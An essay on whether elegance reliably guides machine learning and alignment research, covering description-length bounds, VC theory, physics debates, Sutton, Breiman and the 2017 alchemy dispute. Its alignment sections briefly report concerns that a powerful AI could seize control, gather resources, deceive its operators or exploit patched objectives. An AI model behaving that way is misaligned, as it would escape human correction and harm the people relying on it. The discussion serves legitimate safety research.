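# Elegance as a guide in machine learning and alignment research: when it helped and when it misled

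## What elegance means in AI research, and why it might track truth

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) judge ideas partly by their elegance before they know whether the ideas work. They have called many ideas elegant in both machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs adjust themselves to data, and alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Only some of these ideas held up, meaning that years later they still worked, offered an explanation or gave protection in the systems they were meant for. Research taste, the ability to judge which problems and methods are worth pursuing before the results are in, often relies on elegance, and it is an open question whether it should.

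### Five kinds of elegance

People who call an idea elegant may have any of five properties in mind. One is that the idea makes few assumptions. Nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a new photograph the label of the most similar old one, assumes little more than that similar photographs should have similar labels. Another is that the idea applies widely. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a single measure of intelligence for both humans and machines: average performance across every environment an agent might face, with simpler environments counting for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes the proposal in order to criticize it.

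Symmetry means that something can change without making a difference. A convolutional network, a standard design for recognizing images, applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in a picture, so when a cat moves, the response moves with it. A provable guarantee is a theorem about how well a method will do, such as a limit on how often a trained classifier will err on new cases. Derivation from first principles means that a method follows from a more basic premise. For example, if every measurement equals the true value plus random noise that follows a bell curve, the fitted curve that makes the data most probable is the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. A researcher who starts from that assumption about noise therefore arrives at the least-squares method without having picked it.

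These properties can conflict, so it matters which kind of elegance someone is praising. The convolutional network gains its symmetry by adding an assumption about pictures, and the symmetry does harm if that assumption is wrong.

It also matters what is being called elegant. *Reflecting on beauty* (Jevtić, Kostić and Maksimović, 2024) distinguishes the beauty of mathematical objects, of theorems about them and of the proofs of those theorems, and compares the three to a landscape, photographs of it and the camera's lenses. In AI research, the useful distinction is between a theory (an account of how learning or agency works), a method (a procedure run on a computer) and a proof. A short proof may be about a complicated method, and a tidy theory may yield no usable method.

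### Training and generalization

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, introduces machine learning with an example in which conservationists want to count the European seabass that pass through a narrow strait. An underwater camera photographs everything that moves, and someone labels a sample of the photographs by hand as seabass or not. In training, a learning algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces those labels from features such as the size of the main object and the brightness of the picture. The rule's training error is the share of labelled photographs it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it gets a new photograph wrong. Generalization is how well the rule does on photographs not used in training.

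The rule may be a neural network, a model made of layers of simple units whose connection strengths are learned from data. Training starts with initial strengths, then repeatedly measures the error and adjusts each strength slightly to reduce it.

If we plot each photograph as a point, with size on one axis and brightness on the other, a straight line might separate most of the seabass from everything else. A curve that winds around every stray point would separate them perfectly, but so would countless other curves that would classify the next photograph differently. Because the labels alone don't determine which solution to choose, every learning method has an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that favors some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no method does well in every possible situation, so a bias can only be more or less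 suitable. Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two adequate explanations, is a proposal about which bias to have.

### Why a short description earns trust

The best formal reason to prefer simple rules is a theorem about description length. Its proof starts with a single rule that somebody wrote down before looking at any labels. The rule's training error is its error on m randomly drawn examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that the rule's true error exceeds its training error by √(ln(1/δ) / 2m) or more is at most δ. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, that margin is about 0.012.

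Training spoils this calculation. It looks through a great many rules and keeps one that did well, and among enough bad rules a few will do well by luck. The derivation in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) deals with the difficulty by treating δ as a budget for bad luck and dividing it unevenly among the rules. Let a rule that takes b bits to describe receive the share δ × 2<sup>−b</sup>. All the shares together come to no more than δ, provided that no complete description is also the beginning of a longer one. (Codes with this property are called prefix-free. A conversion in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), which applies bounds of this family to large language models, turns any description of b bits into a prefix-free one for 2 log₂ b + 1 extra bits, or about 14 extra for a description of 100.) Put each rule's own share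 in place of δ in Hoeffding's margin, and with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds for every rule in the language at once:

true error ≤ training error + √( (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05 again, the added term for a rule of 100 bits is about 0.06, so a rule that errs on 2 per cent of the training photographs will, with 95 per cent confidence, err on no more than about 8 per cent of new ones. For a rule of 10,000 bits the added term is 0.59, which is worse than the error rate of a coin toss, so the theorem is useless for such a rule. The added term is smaller for short rules because there are far fewer of them than long ones, so there are fewer chances for one to fit the data by luck.

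The theorem concerns the rule that training produces, and a simple training method can produce a complicated rule. Nearest-neighbour classification takes one sentence to explain, but the rule it produces includes every labelled photograph in the training set.

A neural network with billions of connection strengths can still have a short description, because the relevant length is measured after compression. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that a trained network often compresses into a small file, and cites a bound of this general kind for a network with millions of adjustable strengths. With at least 95 per cent probability, the network's error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, is below 16.6 per cent. Wilson concludes that large networks generalize because they combine great flexibility with a mild preference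 for simple solutions.

Others, including Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, regard the matter as unsettled. They measured complexity by having a sender transmit the training labels in batches, encoding each batch with a network trained only on earlier batches. The measure is the number of bits this takes beyond what the finished network would have needed. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it correlated with generalization error at above 0.9. This strongly supports a link between compression and generalization, but only on two closely related image datasets, and the correlation doesn't show which explains the other.

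### What the bound does not show

The number b depends on the language of description. Any rule, however convoluted, could have a one-bit name in a language built for the purpose. The theorem therefore applies only if the language is fixed before anyone sees the data. It gives no guarantee to someone who finds a rule that fits and then devises a language in which that rule is short. As Sterkenburg stresses, the guarantee holds for any language chosen in advance, including one in which the rules that people find simple have long names.

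Judea Pearl recognised in 1978 that the mathematical advantage comes from choosing from a small set of rules, so a small set of complicated rules would work just as well. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann later built an objection on this point, arguing that "Anti-Occam" algorithms, which favour complex rules, learn just as efficiently. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply that Herrmann left out parts of the definition of an Occam algorithm, and that Anti-Occam algorithms are impossible once those parts are restored. Even so, they defend Occam algorithms as a pragmatic base for practical methods, which does not prove that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true.

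In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, the first of two papers under that title, Sterkenburg (2023) accepts Pearl's point and builds the case for simplicity on it. Simplicity here is a property of the class of rules from which training selects. A class is simple if its rules can reproduce few of the possible ways of labelling a set of examples, and the usual measure of this is the VC dimension. Counting adjustable numbers is not a substitute for this measure. The family of sine curves has only one adjustable number, the frequency, yet it includes curves that can match the labels on arbitrarily large sets of points.

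The argument for simplicity is that training error is guaranteed to be a fair indication of true error only if the classifier is selected from a simple class. People who train classifiers should want that guarantee, so they should keep the class as simple as their knowledge of the problem allows.

The qualification at the end is important because a class that contains a single rule has the strongest guarantee of all and leaves nothing to learn. The guarantee is also only that training will probably find a rule close to the best in the class, and that best rule may be poor if the class suits the problem badly. Knowledge of the problem usually favours richer classes, for which the guarantee is weaker. For classes too rich to carry the original guarantee, Sterkenburg's 2026 paper defends the weaker norm of trading some fit to the data for simplicity. This is a strategy for learning, and it can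 be a clever one even when the process behind the data is very complex.

This argument does not depend on the world being simple. Dominitz and Manski, who oppose Occam's razor as a general principle, quote Sterkenburg, a defender of the razor, on this point, so the two sides differ less than one might expect. Dominitz and Manski know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and they object to Legg and Hutter's measure because it gives simpler environments more weight.

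This argument is even harder to extend from learned rules to research programmes. Nobody fixed a language for describing research ideas before the history of AI began. The photographs are supposed to be independent random draws from one source, but past ideas are not, and there are few of them. Even if we ignored these problems and treated twenty historical cases as twenty examples, a rule of only ten bits for telling good ideas from bad would have an added term of 0.50. Similarly, Sterkenburg reports that philosophers of science generally agree that statistical methods for trading fit against simplicity do little to explain why astronomers should have preferred Copernicus to Ptolemy.

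By analogy, an idea stated briefly before the results came in has had fewer opportunities to be tailored to them, and its success is harder to attribute to luck. The analogy doesn't apply to elegance that people notice only after an idea has succeeded.

### Elegance as ease of processing

Psychology offers a rival explanation for the appeal of elegant ideas, which need not have anything to do with truth. According to the processing fluency theory of Rolf Reber, Norbert Schwarz and Piotr Winkielman, people find a thing more beautiful the more easily they process it. Bloem-Reddy's *Beauty in Machine Learning* lists the features that the three psychologists connect with easy processing. These include simplicity, symmetry and clear contrast, but also repeated exposure, typicality and the viewer's expertise.

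The two explanations overlap. A symmetric or repetitive pattern contains less information, so it is easier to take in and shorter to describe, and someone drawn to fluent ideas will often be drawn to compressible ones. But familiarity makes an idea easier to take in without making its description shorter. A researcher who spent years on probability theory will find a probabilistic account of intelligence natural and an equally compact account in unfamiliar mathematics ugly. If taste is mostly fluency, judgments of elegance should vary with people's education and predict success no better than familiarity does.

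### The argument over beauty in physics

Physicists have debated this openly for most of a century. In 1939, Paul Dirac advised theorists to strive for mathematical beauty, and to prefer it to simplicity when the two conflict. He later held that beautiful equations are a more reliable guide than a temporary disagreement with the data. Steven Weinberg compared the physicist to a horse trainer, in a passage that Jevtić and colleagues quote. A trainer who calls a racehorse beautiful is giving an opinion about whether it is the kind of horse that wins races. In Weinberg's view, taste is a skill learned from past successes. This partly answers the psychologists, since fluency acquired from ideas that worked could help predict which ideas will work, but only while new problems resemble the earlier ones.

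Sabine Hossenfelder has argued the opposite, most prominently in a 2018 book where she blames the pursuit of beauty for decades of stagnation in fundamental physics. In *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Aesthetics in Particle Physics*, Branahl (2024) examines the charge criterion by criterion for theories that go beyond the Standard Model, the established theory of elementary particles. Branahl finds that symmetry, elegance and inevitability all come down to a wish for simplicity, and that all four have repeatedly misled the field.

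Supersymmetry, for example, adds a single symmetry to physics, which sounds economical, but it also gives every known particle a partner and introduces as many as 105 free parameters. Whether that is simple depends on whether one counts principles or particles, and physicists have not consistently used either measure. No experiment has confirmed supersymmetry. But in 1964 Murray Gell-Mann used a symmetry to reduce hundreds of supposedly elementary particles to combinations of three quarks, and Branahl concedes that the scheme's simplicity may have strengthened confidence in it before experiments confirmed it.

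Branahl also draws a distinction that is useful outside physics. In Branahl's view, choosing the simpler of two theories that explain the same observations is much easier to justify than holding out for a simpler theory when the existing one works and has no simpler competitor. Stephen Hawking's complaint that the Standard Model is ugly, because it contains 24 numbers that nobody can derive, is an example of the second, and experiments kept confirming the model's predictions.

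Profumo (2026), in *What Naturalness Measures*, takes a middle position on naturalness, the demand that a theory should not need finely adjusted parameters. Profumo agrees with the critics that confidence in beauty has persisted even though every justification offered for it has failed, and cites Kepler, who in 1596 derived the spacing of the planets from the five regular solids, a beautiful but false construction. Numerical scores of fine-tuning are also unreliable, because they change with the choice of which parameters to call fundamental, much as description length changes with the language used. But Profumo thinks Hossenfelder's critique merges several ideas into one aesthetic target. Some versions of naturalness rest on definite facts about symmetry, or about how little large-scale behaviour depends on small-scale detail, and an attack on beauty does not refute those versions.

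The physics record lacks a comparison group, so it offers limited evidence for either side. Some physicists have proposed minimal models, which give up attractive principles to keep the number of new particles low, but Branahl acknowledges that these have no experimental support either. The disappointments of supersymmetry therefore do not show that less beautiful theories would have done better.

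## The case for trusting elegant theory

Vladimir Vapnik has bluntly defended theory in machine learning. In Moscow in the 1960s, he and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the mathematics behind the VC dimension. At computer science conferences in the 1990s, he kept hearing that "Complex theories do not work, simple algorithms do." He replied in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 2000; first published in 1995) with an old principle: "Nothing is more practical than a good theory."

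Both slogans appeal to a kind of elegance. Vapnik's opponents liked procedures that were short and easy to run. Vapnik wanted methods derived from first principles, with provable guarantees, and he did not mind if the rules they produced were complicated. He rejects Occam's razor as a general principle. He has pointed to a classification problem with few input variables, on which 15,000 examples gave 85 to 87 per cent accuracy and 500,000 gave 98 per cent. He concluded that a good rule for that problem needs far more than a few parameters.

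### What a theory adds to a score

In 1962 Albert Novikoff proved a theorem about the perceptron, an early neural network. If a flat boundary can separate two classes of training examples with a gap of at least ρ on either side, and no example lies further than R from the origin, the perceptron finds a separating boundary after at most R²/ρ² corrections. According to Vapnik, results like this convinced many researchers that a low training error was the only cause of generalization. Engineers treated that principle as self-evident and looked for better ways to fit the data, while Vapnik and Chervonenkis asked when it was true.

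Their answer depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can divide three points in all eight ways, unless the points lie in a row, but they cannot divide any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is three. If the VC dimension is infinite, for any number m there are m points that the rules can label in all 2<sup>m</sup> ways, and a perfect fit to such points is no evidence that a rule will do well on others. If the VC dimension is a finite number h, the rules can label m points in at most (em/h)<sup>h</sup> ways, where e is about 2.718 and m is at least h. With h = 10 and m = 10,000, that is about 10<sup>34</sup> of more than 10<sup>3000</sup> possible labellings, so a rule from the class is very unlikely to match the labels by luck.

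Choosing the rule with the lowest training error is reliable for every source of data if and only if the VC dimension is finite. Vapnik treated this result as central to the subject in *Complete Statistical Theory of Learning*, a 2020 lecture at MIT. Much of the case for theory rests on the "only if". *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) explains that a theory of unlimited samples matters to people with small ones because it supplies necessary conditions that any account of learning by minimizing training error must meet. A researcher can check such a condition before running anything, whereas a benchmark score is available only afterwards. The score measures performance on one source of data with one amount of training, so it does not show how far the circumstances can change before the method fails.

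The condition concerns the worst case, though, so a class that violates it has no guarantee but may still do well on the data somebody actually has. In his book, Vapnik acknowledged that neural networks gave surprisingly good results without a formal guarantee, which he attributed to "the high art of engineering". He also admitted that the practical advantages of support vector machines, which he had derived from his theory, had yet to be proven.

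### A clever God and a brute-force devil

By 2015 deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had transformed computer vision. Vapnik attacked it that year at a conference in Berlin, according to KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* by Zachary Lipton, a deep learning researcher who also spoke there. Borrowing Einstein's figurative God, Vapnik suggested that ideas come either from God, who is clever, or from the devil, who is not. He said that in his own career the devil had always appeared as brute force, and big data and deep learning seemed to him like brute force too. He granted that deep learning solved practical problems, but compared its practitioners to violinists, who can play beautifully without a formal understanding of what they are doing. He thought the proper study of machine learning was like trying to build a Stradivarius.

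Behind the metaphor is an argument about data. A baby does not need billions of labelled examples, so a method that does need them may have missed something about learning. In the MIT lecture, Vapnik turned this charge on the standard use of his own theory. Minimizing training error is a "brute force principle", he argued, because the way to get a better answer is to supply more data. In his alternative, a teacher also supplies predicates, functions that measure some relevant property of an example. (He takes the idea from the saying about a thing that looks, swims and quacks like a duck.) For each predicate φ, the learner considers only rules f that satisfy this equation over the training examples:

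Σ φ(x<sub>i</sub>) f(x<sub>i</sub>) = Σ φ(x<sub>i</sub>) y<sub>i</sub>

Here x<sub>i</sub> is an example and y<sub>i</sub> is its label, 1 or 0. If the task is to recognise handwritten threes and φ measures how symmetric an image is, the images that f classifies as threes must have the same total symmetry as the real threes. Each predicate shrinks the class of admissible rules, so learning needs fewer examples.

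In a 2018 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Vladimir Vapnik set the challenge of matching deep learning's 99.5 per cent accuracy on a standard set of handwritten digits with a hundredth of the 60,000 training examples it had used. He also said that he knew nothing about where good predicates come from, which leaves the hardest part of the problem outside the theory.

Vapnik's reaction to AlphaGo, the program that used neural networks to beat the best human players at Go, was less impressive. He said that Go must not be a very difficult problem. Anyone who reasons this way can never learn from a success that their theory failed to predict. He gave a better answer in 2020, when he returned to the Lex Fridman Podcast. He argued that convolutional networks build in one good predicate, symmetry under shifts of the image, and that nothing so clear had come along in the 25 years since. This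 claim could at least be proved wrong if later designs succeeded without any such principle.

### Why safety might need theory more

Vapnik's guarantee covers only data from the same source as the training examples. But alignment researchers worry most about a system encountering a situation unlike anything in its training.

Defenders of elegant theory start from the lack of experimental evidence. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) defended the mathematical study of ideal agents by arguing that powerful agents did not exist yet, so nobody could experiment on them. Altair also thought that building one to experiment on would be too dangerous, and that the models available in August 2025 did not display the phenomenon being studied.

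Another argument is that people may be unable to recover from the first serious failure. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long favoured mathematical work on alignment, illustrates this in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). He imagines a country that is considering making a man called Bob its dictator. A trial as mock dictator of one town shows how Bob behaves while the townspeople can still remove him, but not how he will behave once he commands the army. Similarly, no safe test reproduces the situation of an AI that could really take control, and if the AI misbehaves in that situation, people may be unable to correct the mistake.

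Patching weaker systems does not remove the difficulty. Developers might give an AI a sensible-looking objective, see it do something harmful and add a rule against that. But for most such objectives, the highest-scoring outcome is something strange that nobody wanted, and a stronger system can get closer to it in a way the rule does not cover. If neither tests nor patches carry over from weak systems to strong ones, developers need knowledge that holds for agents of any design. Elegance here means generality, and on this argument developers need it whether or not anyone finds it beautiful. The argument's weakest step is the assumption that strong systems differ sharply from weak ones. If abilities grow gradually enough, each generation of models is evidence about the next.

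A theory that works in many domains may still fail in a new one. Soares's example is Newtonian mechanics, which was concise and made excellent predictions in a great many domains, but would have misdirected a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. He uses the example to show how hard it is to get a theory right on the first critical try, and he advises keeping the task as small as possible, much as a satellite launch stays within the range where Newton's laws work. The example should also worry anyone inclined to accept a theory of agency because it is elegant, since Newton's theory was elegant and had overwhelming evidence as well.

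Soares expects minds to be messy, and predicts that anyone who learns how language models work will find a jumble of hacks and coincidences. He wants a science of AI because without one nobody can reliably tell real solutions from fake ones. One company can report that its model rarely says offensive things and another that its tests show no ability to deceive, and a regulator has no good way to judge either claim. In a mature science, rival teams would show their understanding by predicting odd failures before anyone saw them, or by writing small programs by hand that do part of what trained networks do. This argument extends Vapnik's complaint about scores to safety, but it supports any kind of understanding, including the inelegant kind that biologists have.

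One reader of the essay replied with the example of the Wright brothers, who discovered that much of the accepted aerodynamic theory was wrong and took their own measurements. According to the reader, they solved the problem of control once their glider was good enough to let them work on it.

### Messy or principled AI

In the 2010s, researchers at MIRI and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about which AI systems to study, even though they agreed about the danger. They argued over whether to align "messy" AI, meaning whatever training or brute-force search produces, or to build "principled" AI from theories resembling Bayesian probability. Both sides believed that a highly intelligent system could have worthless goals, that it would tend to gather resources and deceive its operators, and that patches would not fix these problems.

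MIRI's researchers thought that something messy on the surface might have simple principles that nobody had found yet, and they proposed to look for the algorithm behind it. Minimax, for example, chooses the move whose worst outcome is least bad, which idealizes what a person does when planning in a game. If a program approximates minimax, an observer can explain each move by steps that a person could take. By contrast, a network may learn to guess well whether unproved mathematical statements are true, but its builders would not understand any better what good reasoning under that sort of uncertainty consists of. Soares has confirmed that considerations like these were among his main reasons for favouring agent foundations.

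Christiano doubted that safety researchers, a small minority in the field, would invent a principled system that could compete with the mainstream. He wanted a way to turn any powerful AI technique into an equally powerful aligned one. He also suspected that the details of good reasoning are as hard to formalize as biology. The history of AI offers some support for this, since attempts to write down an idealized version of human thought have often not produced the most capable systems.

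Christiano still valued theory. He believed that almost every technical problem has either a workable solution or a good reason why none exists, and that researchers should search for both. He largely agreed with MIRI on one problem, which was how a system could learn simple rules of reasoning that also work on questions whose answers nobody can check quickly, as scientists' rules also work for distant galaxies. They disagreed mainly about whether theory should supply a replacement for mainstream methods or a way to steer them.

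### The comparison with computation

Altair cites Alan Turing's work as evidence that a theory can precede the thing it describes. In 1936 Turing defined computation using an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and proved limits that apply to every digital computer built since, whatever its materials. Altair thinks agency is similarly independent of what an agent is made of. Archimedes could not have worked out the theory of computation, because nothing in his life would have suggested the idea of a computing machine, but people in Charles Babbage's time could have done so without knowing about transistors. Physicists likewise developed much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had a quantum computer. On this view, researchers already have enough information about agents and only need to understand it.

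Altair also wrote that Turing was trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Readers disputed this, and one, citing Andrew Hodges's biography, recalled that Turing was attacking a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert. Altair welcomed the correction. The claim that Turing's theory transferred to later machines still stands, but Turing is no longer an example of someone who set out to understand a future technology and succeeded.

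An anonymous reader gave the main reply to the analogy, suggesting that computation may be a one-off. Computation has a compact and exact theory, but other concepts that are just as intuitive have proved hard to formalise, and the comparison assumes that agency is one of the lucky cases. Another reader, Mateusz Bagiński, proposed the study of complex systems as an alternative model, where researchers can prove some neat results but must observe or simulate much of the behaviour. For example, Kleiber's law, which relates an animal's metabolic rate to its body mass, was observed before Geoffrey West and colleagues derived it from the networks that distribute resources through the body. The anonymous reader added that people and current AI models are at least partly agents, and that a theory with no implications for either is unlikely to fit the first dangerous system.

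A defender writing as aysja answered with a list of concepts that came from thinking before experiment, including Einstein's analysis of simultaneity, information theory and Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal. Aysja thought that researchers should choose their method to suit the problem, and that a few successes of that size can justify many failures. The critic replied that experiments had tested and corrected all these ideas, and that people forget the elegant ideas that failed.

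Altair accepts that theory needs testing but leaves it for later. The aim is a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but after more than three years of work Altair did not yet have one to test. Cole Wyeth, who shares some of this outlook, did predict that language models would approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method, reasonably well without extra training. Experiments apparently supported this, though Wyeth calls the connection very loose. None of this answers the main objection, which is that Altair gives no reason to group agency with computation rather than with concepts that have defied formalization, despite being "pretty sure" that agency has a natural mathematical form.

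### What the view predicts

If Vapnik is right, methods with guarantees should outlast methods found by trial and error, especially where data are scarce. When an unprincipled method does win, researchers should later be able to trace its success to a principle, as Vapnik does with convolution. If the alignment theorists are right, theorems about ideal agents should describe AI systems later built by means the theorists never considered. Safety measures derived from a general account of the problem should also keep working as models grow stronger, while those developed by patching should fail. The view would be hard to defend if methods without guarantees led for decades on one problem after another, or if the mathematics of agents fitted no agent anyone had built.

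## The case for trusting results over theory

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards), thinks something close to this has already happened. His short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, methods built on researchers' understanding of a problem have repeatedly lost to general methods that use more computation. His examples come from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The chess researchers whose methods lost complained that "brute force" had won, and Vapnik made the same complaint about deep learning.

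### Sutton's argument, step by step

Sutton does not set out his reasoning as premises and a conclusion, but the essay contains an argument of roughly this form:

1. The cost of a unit of computation falls exponentially, so vastly more becomes available within slightly more than the length of a typical research project.
2. Most researchers work as if the amount were fixed. If it were, adding human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance.
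3. The knowledge that researchers build in helps at first, but the benefit levels off and the knowledge can then hold back further progress.
4. Search and learning seem to keep improving however much computation they receive.
5. Therefore, researchers who want lasting progress should work on search and learning, and should stop building in their own picture of the domain.

Sutton's conclusion depends heavily on the end of premise 3. Suppose built-in knowledge gives a program a head start of K points on some test, and each doubling of computation adds g points to a general program's score and g′ points to the score of the program with the knowledge. If g is larger than g′, the general program catches up after K/(g − g′) doublings, which is six when K = 12, g = 3 and g′ = 1. But if g and g′ are equal, it never catches up, and the best program will have both the knowledge and the computation.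 For Sutton's conclusion to hold, therefore, computation must be cheap and built-in knowledge must reduce how much a program gains from it.

Sutton gives three reasons why it would. Built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it harder to scale, time spent on one approach is not spent on the other, and researchers become psychologically committed to what they have built. He concedes that the two approaches need not conflict, but says they tend to in practice. Premise 3 is therefore a generalization from history, and its strength depends on the cases that support it.

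Sutton's essay favours two of the five kinds of elegance, few assumptions and wide generality. He describes the approach that won at chess as simpler than its rivals, and he wants researchers to build in only the general methods by which a system can discover complexity for itself. He opposes putting in symmetries and first-principles accounts of thought by hand, and he tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, because the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He doesn't discuss provable guarantees.

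Even Sutton's opposition to symmetry has an exception, since he notes that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain kinds of invariance. Vapnik thinks convolution supplies the one good predicate in deep learning, so he treats it as evidence for principle, while Sutton treats it as evidence of how little principle a network needs.

### What Breiman thought theory was for

The statistician Leo Breiman had made a different complaint in the 1990s, about theorems. *Remembering Leo Breiman* (Cutler, 2010) describes him as a theoretical probabilist who left a tenured post to work as a consultant. In 1995 he published his reflections after refereeing papers for NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, where he had been struck by the growing emphasis on mathematical theory.

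Breiman thought theory could help people who work with data in four ways. It can reassure them by proving that a method they already trust works, or explain why it works. Occasionally it produces an innovation, a proven idea that applies directly to data. It can also merely suggest something worth trying, as results in approximation theory had suggested one method for estimating functions from noisy data. He admitted that his list of useful theories was incomplete, but he did not expect a fuller one to be long. Other theoretical work had attracted intense activity without affecting the daily practice of statistics. Even good theory sometimes entered the field only after people had found a way to manage without it. Norbert Wiener and others had worked out the mathematics of splitting a series of measurements into frequencies, but statisticians took it up only after John Tukey had found a heuristic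 method.

The record was poor partly because theorists were not answering practitioners' questions. Breiman wanted to know why neural networks with many parameters do not memorize the noise in their training data, why training does not get stuck in poor solutions, and when to stop it. He thought machine learning could develop without mathematical theory but not without scientific inquiry. By inquiry he meant simulations, simplified analogies, comparisons between methods and the occasional useful theorem. His first question is still open, and Wilson disagrees with Yang and colleagues about it. Breiman was not promoting neural networks, which he called the field's current panacea.

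In his later paper on the "two cultures" of statistics, Breiman (2001) also argued that theory can describe the wrong process. Most statisticians began by assuming a formula that had generated the data, such as a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, and then proved things about the formula. If nature works differently, the theorems are still true of the formula but don't describe the process that produced the data. The derivation of least squares from bell-curve noise carries this risk because it assumes the noise follows a bell curve without testing whether it does. The other culture, which Breiman put at 2 per cent of statisticians, treated the process as unknown and chose models by how accurately they predicted.

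Breiman also saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy. Anyone can read a single decision tree, which classifies a case by a series of yes-or-no questions. A random forest, his own invention, combines the votes of many such trees and usually predicts better, but nobody can follow how it reaches a prediction. The statistician Bradley Efron objected, in a comment printed with the paper, that the whole point of science is to open up black boxes. Breiman answered that an accurate black box can supply more reliable information about nature than a readable model that fits badly. His answer assumes that the investigator can measure accuracy, which was true for the datasets he discussed.

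### The alchemy exchange

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, received a "test of time" award at NIPS for their ten-year-old paper on random features, a shortcut that lets kernel methods handle large datasets. A kernel method compares inputs through a fixed similarity function and learns only how to weight the comparisons. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become "alchemy", which he meant partly as praise. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes him crediting alchemists with metallurgy, medicines, dyes and glass, but adding that they also believed they could turn base metals into gold and cure diseases with leeches.

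One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training and often makes training much faster. Its inventors said it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the change in the signals reaching each layer as the earlier layers learn. Rahimi complained that nobody had established why reducing it should help, or even what the term meant. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) made much the same criticism in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, saying that the explanation sounded technical but had never been stated precisely.

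The speech infuriated Yann LeCun of Facebook, one of the pioneers of deep learning, and Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) soon reported the quarrel. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the charge of alchemy insulting and, more importantly, wrong. Understanding is good, he wrote, but inventing new methods and even new tricks is a separate goal, and invention usually comes first. The telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before the aerodynamics of flight. He argued that this happens because theorists naturally study simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He compared criticizing deep learning for lacking a theory to criticizing James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who later worked out the limits on its efficiency.

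He also thought the criticism was dangerous. Neural networks have non-convex loss functions, so the error that training reduces can have many separate low points, and no theorem guaranteed that training would find a good one. According to LeCun, the field abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because of this lack of guarantees, despite ample evidence that they worked. Researchers moved to convex problems, in which every local minimum is also a global one, and to what he called "glorified template matching". He included "1957-style random feature methods" among the mistakes, criticizing the work that had just won the award. He compared such researchers to someone who looks for lost car keys under a street light despite knowing they dropped them somewhere else.

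Two of LeCun's historical examples are less clear-cut than he makes them sound. He says that the computer preceded computer science, but Altair's example of Turing suggests the opposite. Radio did come before information theory, as LeCun says, but after James Clerk Maxwell's equations had predicted radio waves. LeCun wrote that technology "almost always" comes before theory, and a list of favourable examples can't establish how often it does. The examples do establish that a missing theory is weak evidence against a method that works.

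Some of the attitude he described persisted in 2015, when KDnuggets' *Deep Learning and the Triumph of Empiricism* reported that many researchers who had fought to ground the field in mathematics and guarantees regarded deep learning as a fad, or even a step backwards. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, recalls that Jack Edmonds, in the paper that defined polynomial time as a standard for efficient algorithms, hoped that no rigid criterion would hold back practical algorithms that failed to meet it. The post nevertheless defends searching under the streetlight, arguing that someone who wants to understand the terrain, rather than find a particular set of keys, does well to start where the light is good and extend it outwards. A commenter applied LeCun's metaphor to practitioners instead, suggesting that they were the ones under the lamp,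 improving their benchmark scores while tiny changes to an image could still make their networks fail.

### What Rahimi was asking for

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that "Math for math's sake won't help" and that the problem was one of teaching. Experts like LeCun had built intuitions by running more experiments than almost anyone else, but newcomers saw only whole models that worked as if by magic. Rahimi wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would let people pass on what they knew, which was not quite the demand for theorems that LeCun had answered. He also agreed that alchemical methods were important because they solve immediate problems quickly. LeCun had advised him to fix the problem instead of complaining. Rahimi replied that a colleague had told him the same thing a year before, and that he had found the task too big for a small group.

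*An Addendum to Alchemy* (Recht, 2017) explained that when Recht and Rahimi called for rigour, they chiefly meant better experiments, like those a physicist runs to isolate one cause in a complicated system. They objected that empiricism had come to mean beating benchmarks or trying things until they worked. They weren't asking anyone to invent less, and they regretted that Rahimi had accidentally skipped a sentence in the talk praising how well batch normalization works. The addendum also weakened one of the talk's examples. A colleague's training run had broken after a change in how the software rounded numbers, but the cause turned out to be an ordinary bug, in which a setting had gone from 0.999 to 1 and made the program divide by zero. In other, more troubling cases, adding up the same numbers in a different order could send training to a very different solution.

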